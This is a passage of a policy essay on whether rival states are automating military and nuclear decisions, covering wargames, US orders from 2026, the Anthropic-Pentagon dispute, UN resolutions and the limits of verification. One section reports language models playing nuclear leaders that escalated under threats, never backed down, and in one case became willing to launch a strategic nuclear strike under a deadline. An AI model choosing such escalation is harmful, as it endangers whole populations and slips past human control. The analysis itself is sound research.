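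Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to pre-delegation or automation, but they don't give a rate, as they do for nuclear alert, nuclear use and hacking. Four plans among the 59 teams with the vulnerability would be about 7%. The true figure could be much higher, because teams had to think of the idea themselves and write it down, and others may have favoured it without mentioning it.

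Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were willing to remove the human from the loop, but their examples are better evidence of pre-delegation than of automatic launch. "Dead hand orders" could be instructions to officers, like Eisenhower's, and an "autonomous" command system could be one disconnected from outside networks. The fourth team put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff. Another player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged autonomy but also a return to analogue equipment, which makes sense because a state that fears hackers has a good reason not to give its computers more authority.

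The third link in the four-link claim about automation is A's decision to delegate. The wargame provides some evidence that frightened players will delegate, but they feared an attack on their command system, as American and Soviet officials had in the Cold War. They did not learn whether people or machines made Other State's decisions. The game also can't show whether B would delegate in response, because nobody played Other State.

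### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with three language models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each side chose its moves without seeing the other's, and could announce one thing while doing another.

Threats more often made the other side escalate than comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew. They rarely launched a strategic nuclear attack. One model that seemed passive in crises without a time limit became willing to launch one when it faced defeat by a deadline. A military that tested such a model only in exercises without a deadline might give it authority without knowing how it would behave under pressure.

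Language models made the decisions in these simulations from the start, so no leader had to choose whether to delegate. The results are relevant to the claim mainly because they suggest how badly things could go if both sides automated. A government that took these results seriously might prefer to stay slower than its rival rather than automate. The models are also poor substitutes for human leaders. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

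### Would leaders behave like the people in these studies?

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments that tested both the public and elites such as politicians or officials. The effect went in the same direction for both groups in over 98% of the pairs and was about the same size in almost 90%. If this holds for autonomous weapons, leaders who hear that a rival is building them should also become keener to build their own.

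But the gap between leaders and the public is larger on nuclear questions. Automation made Putin's threat more believable to the public, but members of Parliament put the chance of an attack at about 39% whether he or the computer was in control. Training can also make a difference. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, the West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

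Public opinion can influence leaders directly. In an experiment also cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. An American president could likewise point to Gallup's 53% when asking Congress to pay for autonomous weapons. Public opinion would have less influence on delegation, because the 79% who want a human to make the final decision can't object if they don't know that a weapon's settings have been changed to let it decide.

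Wargames are closer than surveys to real decisions in some ways. Schneider and colleagues checked whether people had understood the scenario, and 97.5% of those who played an online version of the game answered correctly, compared with 73% of those who read the same material in a survey. But only 16% of their players had technical or policy expertise in nuclear matters. A team could also plan to pre-delegate without deciding which generals to trust or writing the generals' instructions, which Eisenhower's officials had to do.

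### The missing experiment

An experiment on whether people automate to match a rival would need to change what they believe about the rival's delegation to AI, then measure how much they delegate themselves. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) provides part of the method. Players of several economic games could let an AI choose for them, either openly or in secret. In the stag hunt, an assurance game, they delegated 24% of their decisions when this was visible and 29% when it was hidden. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they expected others to delegate. A military version would give players that expectation before they chose.

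Participants could read an intelligence report about B and then decide how much human control to keep over their own forces. The report would vary three things independently:

- whether B intends to attack or only wants security
- whether B's missiles could destroy most of A's forces
- whether B's officers approve each attack or its software decides.

Each participant would read one of the eight combinations, chosen at random. B's missiles would have to arrive equally fast whether people or software fired them. Otherwise, participants might automate because of the missiles' speed, and the researcher would mistake this for a response to B's software.

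The participants would then choose whether to have a human in, on or out of the loop. They should choose separately for a ship's missile defence, a drone attack on vehicles and nuclear retaliation, because someone might sensibly automate the first and not the others. They also need alternatives to automation, such as decoys, better communications or a proposal that both sides keep people in charge, because the experiment would exaggerate automation's appeal if it were the only way to respond to B.

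Before choosing, participants would estimate their chance of losing if they kept human approval. This would test the second link, between believing that B has automated and feeling at a disadvantage. If B's software didn't raise their estimates but they still automated, they would be imitating B for some other reason, such as prestige. Another version could describe B's software as fast but often wrong, to test the possibility Work raised that bad decision-makers could displace better ones.

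Suppose 20% of the experiment's participants would let software attack without approval when B keeps its officers in charge, and 30% would when B has automated. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 290 people in each group, or 580 in all. Schneider and colleagues' wargame had exactly 580 players, but they made their decisions in teams. With 30 teams in each group, the share allowing such attacks would have to rise from 20% to about 53% for the same chance of detection. It might therefore be best to start with a large survey of serving officers, then use a smaller wargame to learn how they argue about the decision.

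A survey of this kind would not test the fourth link, in which B responds to A. Testing it would require two teams to play each other over several rounds. Each team would set its own level of human control and receive an unreliable report of the other's. In some games, the researcher would insert a false report that one side had automated. If the claim is right, both sides should have less human control several rounds later than in games without the false report, even if neither wanted to automate at the start.

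## Are the United States, China and Russia automating in response to one another?

The best available evidence is what the three governments have built and ordered, and the reasons their officials have given. Public reasons can mislead, since officials choose them to persuade. But if fear of a rival's automation were a main cause, officials should mention it often when they announce new weapons or change the rules. It comes up in a few American documents, but in most other announcements, officials in all three countries give reasons that would apply even if their rivals still required a human to approve every shot.

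### American orders in 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon in January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

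Two of the strategy's seven main projects are especially relevant to delegation. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for "battle management and decision support", from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and hitting it. Hegseth describes this as decision support, but an agent that works through all of those steps may need only a change of settings to make the decisions itself.

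Hegseth calls military AI a race and mentions adversaries several times, but he names no country and doesn't claim that any adversary has handed decisions to machines. He thinks the United States is ahead and should extend its lead.

Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which could still worry a foreign reader. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what its makers intend, although Hegseth may have meant agreement between Pentagon offices. A Chinese analyst who assumed the first meaning would conclude that the Americans are willing to field machines they can't fully control.

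In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Donald Trump came closer to presenting automation as a response to rivals. He complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy while competitors deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He then ordered the 90-day update of Directive 3000.09.

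That is the first link, a belief about rivals, followed by an order that could lead to the third, American delegation. But Trump didn't argue that American oversight should be looser because foreign oversight is, and the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable and to respect the chain of command. It contains no evidence about the competitors. In a later section, Trump tells the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying how foreign countries use and govern AI. This suggests that the agencies still had a lot to learn, though he may only have wanted them to keep up with a fast-changing subject.

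The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive seems to have been published by early December, so foreign governments must still rely on the 2023 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes two laws that entitle Congress to more information. One requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons. The other requires a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

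Some members of Congress want to move more slowly. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was long enough to work out how the new rules might endanger American troops. He pointed out that the United States might lose access to foreign bases after a friendly-fire accident, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing one. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

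On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that a military needs to adapt quickly rather than have a particular drone. In Vincent's account, he didn't argue that China or Russia had taken people out of the loop.

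The officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command described its mission in a memo of 30 November. They want to have large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons "while winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A $30,000 drone wins the cost exchange if the enemy has to fire a $3 million missile to stop it, whether a pilot or a computer flies the drone.

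The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times as much as before, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). The English report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, is short and neutral, and does not suggest that American machines will choose whom to kill.

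### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Hegseth's January strategy then required that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use." Anthropic was willing to change many of its terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

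On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court undid the injunction on 8 April, according to the Congressional Research Service.

According to Paul Scharre's CNAS commentary *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon's view is that it needs the best AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to run them.

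The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a fast but bad decision-maker can beat a slower, better one, a question Robert Work had asked in 2016. If Amodei is right about reliability, a rival that put today's models in charge of its weapons would probably hurt itself, and the United States would gain nothing by copying it. The Pentagon could reply that models improve quickly and that it needs to practise with them before a rival has a reliable one.

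The United States also had a reason unrelated to its rivals. It didn't want a supplier to decide what its military may do. Trump's June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

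The dispute changed how far a company could restrict future uses of its AI, but it didn't transfer any decision from a person to a machine. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Scharre doubts that the change will speed up American military AI much, because he thinks bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold it back far more than ethical rules do.

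The argument about rivals may still have mattered by making restrictions harder to defend. In Gallup's 2025 poll, support for AI weapons rose by 14 points when the question mentioned other nations building them first. If the same happens inside governments, fear of a rival's automation could weaken opposition to programmes that officials already wanted for other reasons. Officials would then rarely give that fear as the reason for a weapon, even though it had helped the weapon's supporters win.

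### What China has built and what it fears

China's military has written for years about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is built into weapons, planning and command, as computer networks are in the earlier "informationized" warfare. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. A military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots.

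Outsiders can learn very little about delegation from these displays. In 2025 Norinco, a state arms maker, unveiled a vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to carry out support tasks by itself. That October, Reuters reported that researchers at a university in Xi'an had used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. If a commander then chooses the plan, such software is decision support, however fast it is.

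American officials have sometimes treated much weaker evidence as alarming. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal strikes. Arms companies have a reason to exaggerate what their drones can do, and even accurate advertising wouldn't show what Chinese officers allow their own drones to do.

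Some Chinese statements are more worrying. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), the analyst Gregory Allen quotes Zeng Yi, a senior Norinco executive, predicting that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. Zeng was selling weapons too, but he spoke at a defence forum in Beijing, and he expected AI to take over much of the work of command. His prediction isn't a government order, but it is a fair reason to think that some influential people in China want to delegate much more to AI.

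The Chinese government's own position is unclear. In 2018 it told a UN meeting in Geneva that it considered a lethal weapon unacceptable only if it had all four of these features: it works without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do things its makers didn't expect. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it in good faith and still field drones that choose their own targets, as long as somebody could call them back.

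Chinese officers watch American programmes. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) how closely they had studied Project Maven and the Third Offset, the strategy that Robert Work promoted to win back America's military lead. The title comes from a Chinese idea that combat may one day become too fast for humans to follow. Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission, as saying, "If you don't disrupt, you'll be disrupted!"

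Robert Work justified his strategy partly by China's spending on robotics, and Chinese officers then took the strategy as a reason to hurry. This is the best example of the two countries reacting to each other. But it is evidence of a general race in military technology, rather than a race to automate decisions about lethal force, because Work kept promising that humans would make those decisions. A Chinese officer who believed him would still have had reason to worry about falling behind.

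The 2019 white paper points to the same fear. It accuses the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority", admits that the Chinese military lags far behind the leading ones, and warns of technological surprise and a growing "generation gap". These fears are about American intentions and how well American forces could fight, and they don't depend on whether an American officer approves each strike.

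The Chinese military also has internal problems that make AI attractive. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, wrote in 2019 about the "five incapables", a Chinese military slogan used to criticize some officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A military with these concerns about its officers would want software to help them even if no other country had any.

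China might not want software to replace its commanders. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders couldn't test or trust. The Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and a machine that attacked without orders would threaten that control as much as a disobedient general would.

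If authoritarian governments drift naturally towards total automation, as Work hypothesised, so much doubt among Chinese experts is surprising. Their published articles may not represent what senior officers think, and their doubts about today's software could disappear when it improves. But the articles are at least direct evidence of what Chinese experts think, which Work's hypothesis was not.

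### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Russia is the only one of the three fighting a large war against an enemy with similar drones, so that war should be the easiest place to see militaries pushing each other to automate. Both Russia and Ukraine now use drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight, because jamming tends to cut the link to the pilot just as the drone gets close.

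Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would need an average of between six and seven drones per hit at 15%, but fewer than one and a half at 75%. Commanders would want that improvement even if they hadn't heard about Russian automation. The pilot usually still picks the target, so the guidance automates the steering much more than the decision to attack.

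Jamming can also be countered without autonomy. In 2024 Russian units began to use large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block. The pilot keeps full control until impact. Ukraine soon copied the idea. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, so autonomy still has a use, but both armies, under enormous pressure, adopted a technology that keeps a human in the loop because it worked.

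Countries have also copied each other's military organisations. Ukraine announced a separate branch for unmanned systems in February 2024, Russia's defence minister announced one that December, and Hegseth announced his command in September 2026 with Ukraine as his example. These dates don't establish that fear spread from one country to the next, since the United States was learning from a friendly country, and an army can set up a drone branch without letting drones choose targets.

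At the Geneva talks, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should remain in control of weapons but argued that each state should choose the form of that control, which leaves Russia plenty of freedom. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly flexible, though Russians and Americans may each read more into the other's wording than into their own.

Russian leaders mention American missile defences much more than American AI when they explain their most unusual weapons. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and described them as a response to America's withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. Poseidon would have to navigate by itself for much of its journey, so Russia was automating part of a nuclear weapon, but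 it was doing so because it feared that American defences would stop its ordinary missiles.

Russians sometimes use automation itself as a threat. On 31 July 2025, during an online argument with Trump, the former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded him how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The next day, Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions". He did not suggest building an American dead hand, though this was an obvious occasion to do so if he were inclined to. However, he may have taken the remark as a general nuclear threat rather than a statement about an automated system.

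### Reasons officials give

American officials have linked their country's automation to a rival's most clearly in predictions. According to the Congressional Research Service, some senior military and defence leaders have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory group with Work as its vice-chairman, went a little further, calling defence against AI-capable enemies without AI "an invitation to disaster" because people would be too slow to stop their attacks.

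Other officials have given reasons for automating that sound similar but don't depend on a rival's use of AI. In April 2021 General John Murray, who ran the US Army's modernisation command, asked whether one person could make 100 separate decisions about a swarm of attacking drones, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary. He was worried about the number of drones, which would give defenders the same problem if each had a human pilot.

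In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The plan could only have worked if one person could supervise several machines, so it created pressure to automate, but that pressure came from the size of China's forces rather than from their AI.

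| Who | Main reason given | Kind of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2018 | American missile defences | Rival's capabilities |
| Chinese white paper, 2019 | A widening technology gap with a hostile America | Rival's intentions and capabilities |
| US commission on AI, 2021 | People too slow to stop AI-enabled attacks | Rival's automation |
| General Murray, 2021 | Too many drones for one person | Rival's capabilities |
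| Hicks, 2023 | China's larger forces | Rival's capabilities |
| Trump, June 2026 | Competitors use autonomy with little oversight | Rival's automation |
| Hegseth, September 2026 | Lessons from Ukraine | None in particular |

These examples aren't a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of fear is. But both examples of the fear of automation are American, and neither the commission nor Trump pointed to a specific decision that a rival had given to a machine. The commission also worried mainly about speed, which can be a problem even if the attacker hasn't automated.

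Scharre expects the pressure to become more direct. In his CNAS commentary, he predicts that autonomy will make possible huge swarms that overwhelm human defenders, and that the defending side will then use more autonomy to cope. In that case one side's automation would cause the other's, because the swarm could not fly without automation. Automation would spread first through defences, where the case for removing people is already strongest. Its spread beyond defences would depend on whether the same software could also choose targets for an attack.

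Arms makers have a commercial interest in this competition. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the autonomous weapons maker Anduril, is one of three people leading Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare that Hegseth announced on the same day as the new command. Luckey may give excellent advice, since few people know more about what these weapons can do. But a study he helps lead is unlikely to conclude that the United States needs fewer autonomous weapons, and any evidence of Chinese automation would help Anduril sell them.

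Within the military, a new command gives some officers budgets and promotions that depend on autonomous systems, while pilots and tank crews have reasons to resist such systems.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Americans have badly overestimated a rival's weapons before. In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new long-range bombers over an air show near Moscow, reportedly sending some round twice to make the fleet look larger. American analysts came to expect the Soviet Union to have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

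The missile gap followed almost immediately. In the late 1950s, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy warned of the danger in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. Soviet boasting had encouraged the error, and so had the US Air Force, which would receive most of the new missiles and usually gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

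The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara, still defence secretary, admitted that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He added that the American build-up had probably led the Soviet Union to increase its own forces. A false belief had therefore helped to start an arms race. That effect is the hardest part of the claim about automation to observe today.

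There are good reasons to suspect a similar mistake about autonomy. American officials describe their rivals as unconcerned about human control, while Chinese experts write about systems they can't trust. Companies advertise autonomy that may not work, as Soviet leaders advertised missiles they didn't have. American strategy papers could also mislead Chinese readers. Hegseth writes about racing and removing barriers, but Scharre describes a Pentagon that struggles to buy anything quickly.

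Past exaggeration doesn't prove that today's fears are exaggerated. Analysts have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than American experts expected. Autonomy may be especially easy to underestimate because a state can switch it on without building anything. Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap by letting Americans count Soviet launchers, but they couldn't correct a mistaken belief about autonomy in the same way, so that belief could last much longer.

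### Nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia and China have all said that humans should control nuclear launch. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the US nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decisions but that the military must never let it make them. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised that November, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The same month, China agreed with the United States that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

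AI has a fairly small role in American nuclear operations so far. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) conclude that this use of AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Officials are more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, and Scharre and Depp give the example of cybersecurity for NC3, the systems that detect an attack and carry nuclear orders.

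American officials would probably treat the automation of nuclear launch as more urgent if they believed that Russia or China was doing it and that this put the United States at a disadvantage. The low priority they give it is some evidence against a spiral of nuclear automation, at least for now. Secret programmes could exist, but secrecy would make it harder for a rival to notice them and respond.

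The American rules have become less clear, however. The framework that accompanied Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI banned the use of AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Trump's June 2026 memorandum revoked Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Congress had by then made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a presidential nuclear order. The change therefore probably doesn't mean that anyone plans to automate a launch, but Russian or Chinese officials might be less sure of that.

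Even cybersecurity could involve delegating some decisions to software. Wrongly disconnecting an ordinary computer does little harm, but in a nuclear crisis, a commander who suddenly lost contact with a headquarters might not know whether software had cut the link or an enemy had destroyed the building. A person should probably have to approve cutting such a link, or at least be able to restore it immediately.

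AI that supports conventional forces could affect nuclear decisions without being part of a nuclear system. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. If similar software wrongly reported that Russian mobile missiles were leaving their bases, American commanders would have more reason to believe a later false alarm.

Conventional drones have a more direct link to nuclear escalation. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use if there is reliable information that a massive attack by aircraft, missiles or drones has been launched and is crossing the border. Suppose a neighbour sends 500 drones towards Russian airfields. Russian officers might have only a few minutes to work out whether the drones carry small explosives or are clearing the way for something worse. They would face the same problem whether human pilots or software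 had chosen the targets.

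## Can states prove that humans control their weapons?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", words that the UN General Assembly quoted in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The promise covers only that decision, so it leaves out conventional weapons, including drones, and the software that detects an attack and recommends a response. If a Chinese computer reported American missiles, recommended a counterattack and gave Xi three minutes to approve it, China would still be keeping the promise.

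The two presidents didn't define human control or arrange any way to check it. They signed no treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

Britain, France and the United States have promised more. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement to a UN committee on behalf of all three, repeats their commitment to human control and involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" should cover warning and advice, and "executing" the launch itself. Relying on a warning computer whose assessment nobody checked would therefore break this promise, but not the one Biden made with Xi.

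Each government still decides for itself which actions are critical. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to analyse vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That analysis could be anything from sorting maintenance records to judging whether a radar track is a missile, and a Russian officer reading the remark would not be able to tell which.

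A third promise, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, covers military AI in general. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and France but not China or Russia. They promise to test their systems, train people to resist automation bias, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding, and a state can follow it without having a person approve each attack. The first version also repeated the three Western powers' promise about nuclear weapons almost word for word, but the United States dropped it from the final version in November 2023.

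### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico then tried to get all the nuclear powers to make such a promise. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, in which it demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including any parts that use AI. It urges nuclear states to declare in published policies that these systems will never start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks them to tell other countries how they put this into practice, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding.

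The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

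They gave quite different reasons. France, Britain and the United States said the text didn't sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI. Russia thought the whole discussion was premature and wanted it to take place mainly among nuclear states, as part of broader talks on strategic stability. According to a United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate also complained that countries have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any promise could be interpreted in different ways.

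India agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear states. Pakistan thought the resolution neglected risks outside nuclear command, control and communications and ignored differences in how much nuclear states disclose.

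These votes are not evidence that six governments want computers to launch missiles. France repeated the three Western powers' promise in the same paragraph in which it rejected the text. The resolution also demands more than the nuclear powers have promised, because it covers the whole command system, which might include software that merely reroutes a message around a broken link. The United States also objected to the UN's involvement. It supported a more general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

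Russia's complaint about definitions was correct, though it may have been a convenient excuse. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also said the text didn't address what human control of nuclear weapons specifically requires. If human control only requires a person to press a button, a government could comply while giving that person ten seconds to decide and no independent evidence.

### Little progress in 2026

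Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in February 2026 signed its declaration. The United States and China weren't among them, according to *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs that cites the *Beijing Daily*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired the same month. The members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty then ended their 2026 review conference without agreeing on a final document.

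The UN General Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for the session that began in autumn 2026. The nuclear-weapon states also consulted one another that autumn while Donald Trump talked of denuclearisation, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In November, separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment to restrict them, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

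On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that states might find it easier to cooperate on questions involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other questions about either. This seems plausible, since no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war. But a rival learns very little from a promise that is easy to make because nobody has to give anything up.

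### What a promise is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Such a statement may barely change a rival's mind. Suppose state A thinks there is a 30% chance that state B has automated some of its weapons, and B then promises that humans are in control. Suppose also that B would be 95% likely to make this promise if humans were in control, and 90% likely if it had automated, because it would want to hide the automation. A should then lower its estimate from 30% to about 29%.

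If B had refused to make the promise, A should have raised its estimate to 46%. Refusing to make a promise that almost every government would make is therefore fairly strong evidence, although making it is only weak evidence. This gives governments a reason to make such promises even if nobody finds them very reassuring.

A promise can also affect the country that makes it. An American engineer whose boss wants to remove a human check can point to a written policy, and a member of Congress can ask whether the Pentagon is following it. That could prevent some automation even if no Chinese official believed the policy.

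A government needs a costly signal to substantially change a rival's belief, meaning one that a government with something to hide would usually be unwilling to send. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government can sink costs by paying for something now, or tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word.

Laws and public promises constrain a government. Congress has made it US policy to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order, so a president who automated a launch could face hearings and a scandal. But these constraints only work if somebody discovers the violation. A secret change to a program might never cause a scandal, and few people in China or Russia could safely expose such a change.

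Sinking costs avoids this problem because the government has already paid. B could spend heavily on protected command posts and backup communications, which give its leaders time to think, and satellites might photograph some of the building work. This would reassure A that B didn't need to automate, but not that B hadn't done so, because a state with an automatic launch system would also want good communications. To convince A, B would have to show something that only a state with people in charge would be willing to show, which brings back the problem of how to show it.

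### Why a setting is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors have usually checked physical things. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Anyone with the right training could check such a reading against an objective standard.

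AI has no equivalent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do, but Fujimoto and Benz say the field's methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Better methods would solve only part of the problem, because human control depends on what surrounds the network. The same target-recognition model could send its results to a captain or straight to a missile, so an inspector who understood the model perfectly would still need to know where the results go.

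The second difficulty is that a state can remove human control quickly. A country that has cut up its missiles under a treaty would need months or years to build new ones, so an inspection in May is still useful in June. But if B can remove the approval step in five minutes, an inspection on Monday gives A little assurance about Thursday. Even if B honestly intends on Monday to keep people in charge, it could change its mind during a crisis, when A most needs to know whether they still are.

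The third difficulty is secrecy. States guard their nuclear command systems more closely than almost anything else, because somebody who knows how a launch order travels may be able to block or forge one. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, most teams that could hack the rival's nuclear command did so once the rival had invaded. A real government that let inspectors examine its command software would have to assume that the inspection might help someone plan such an attack.

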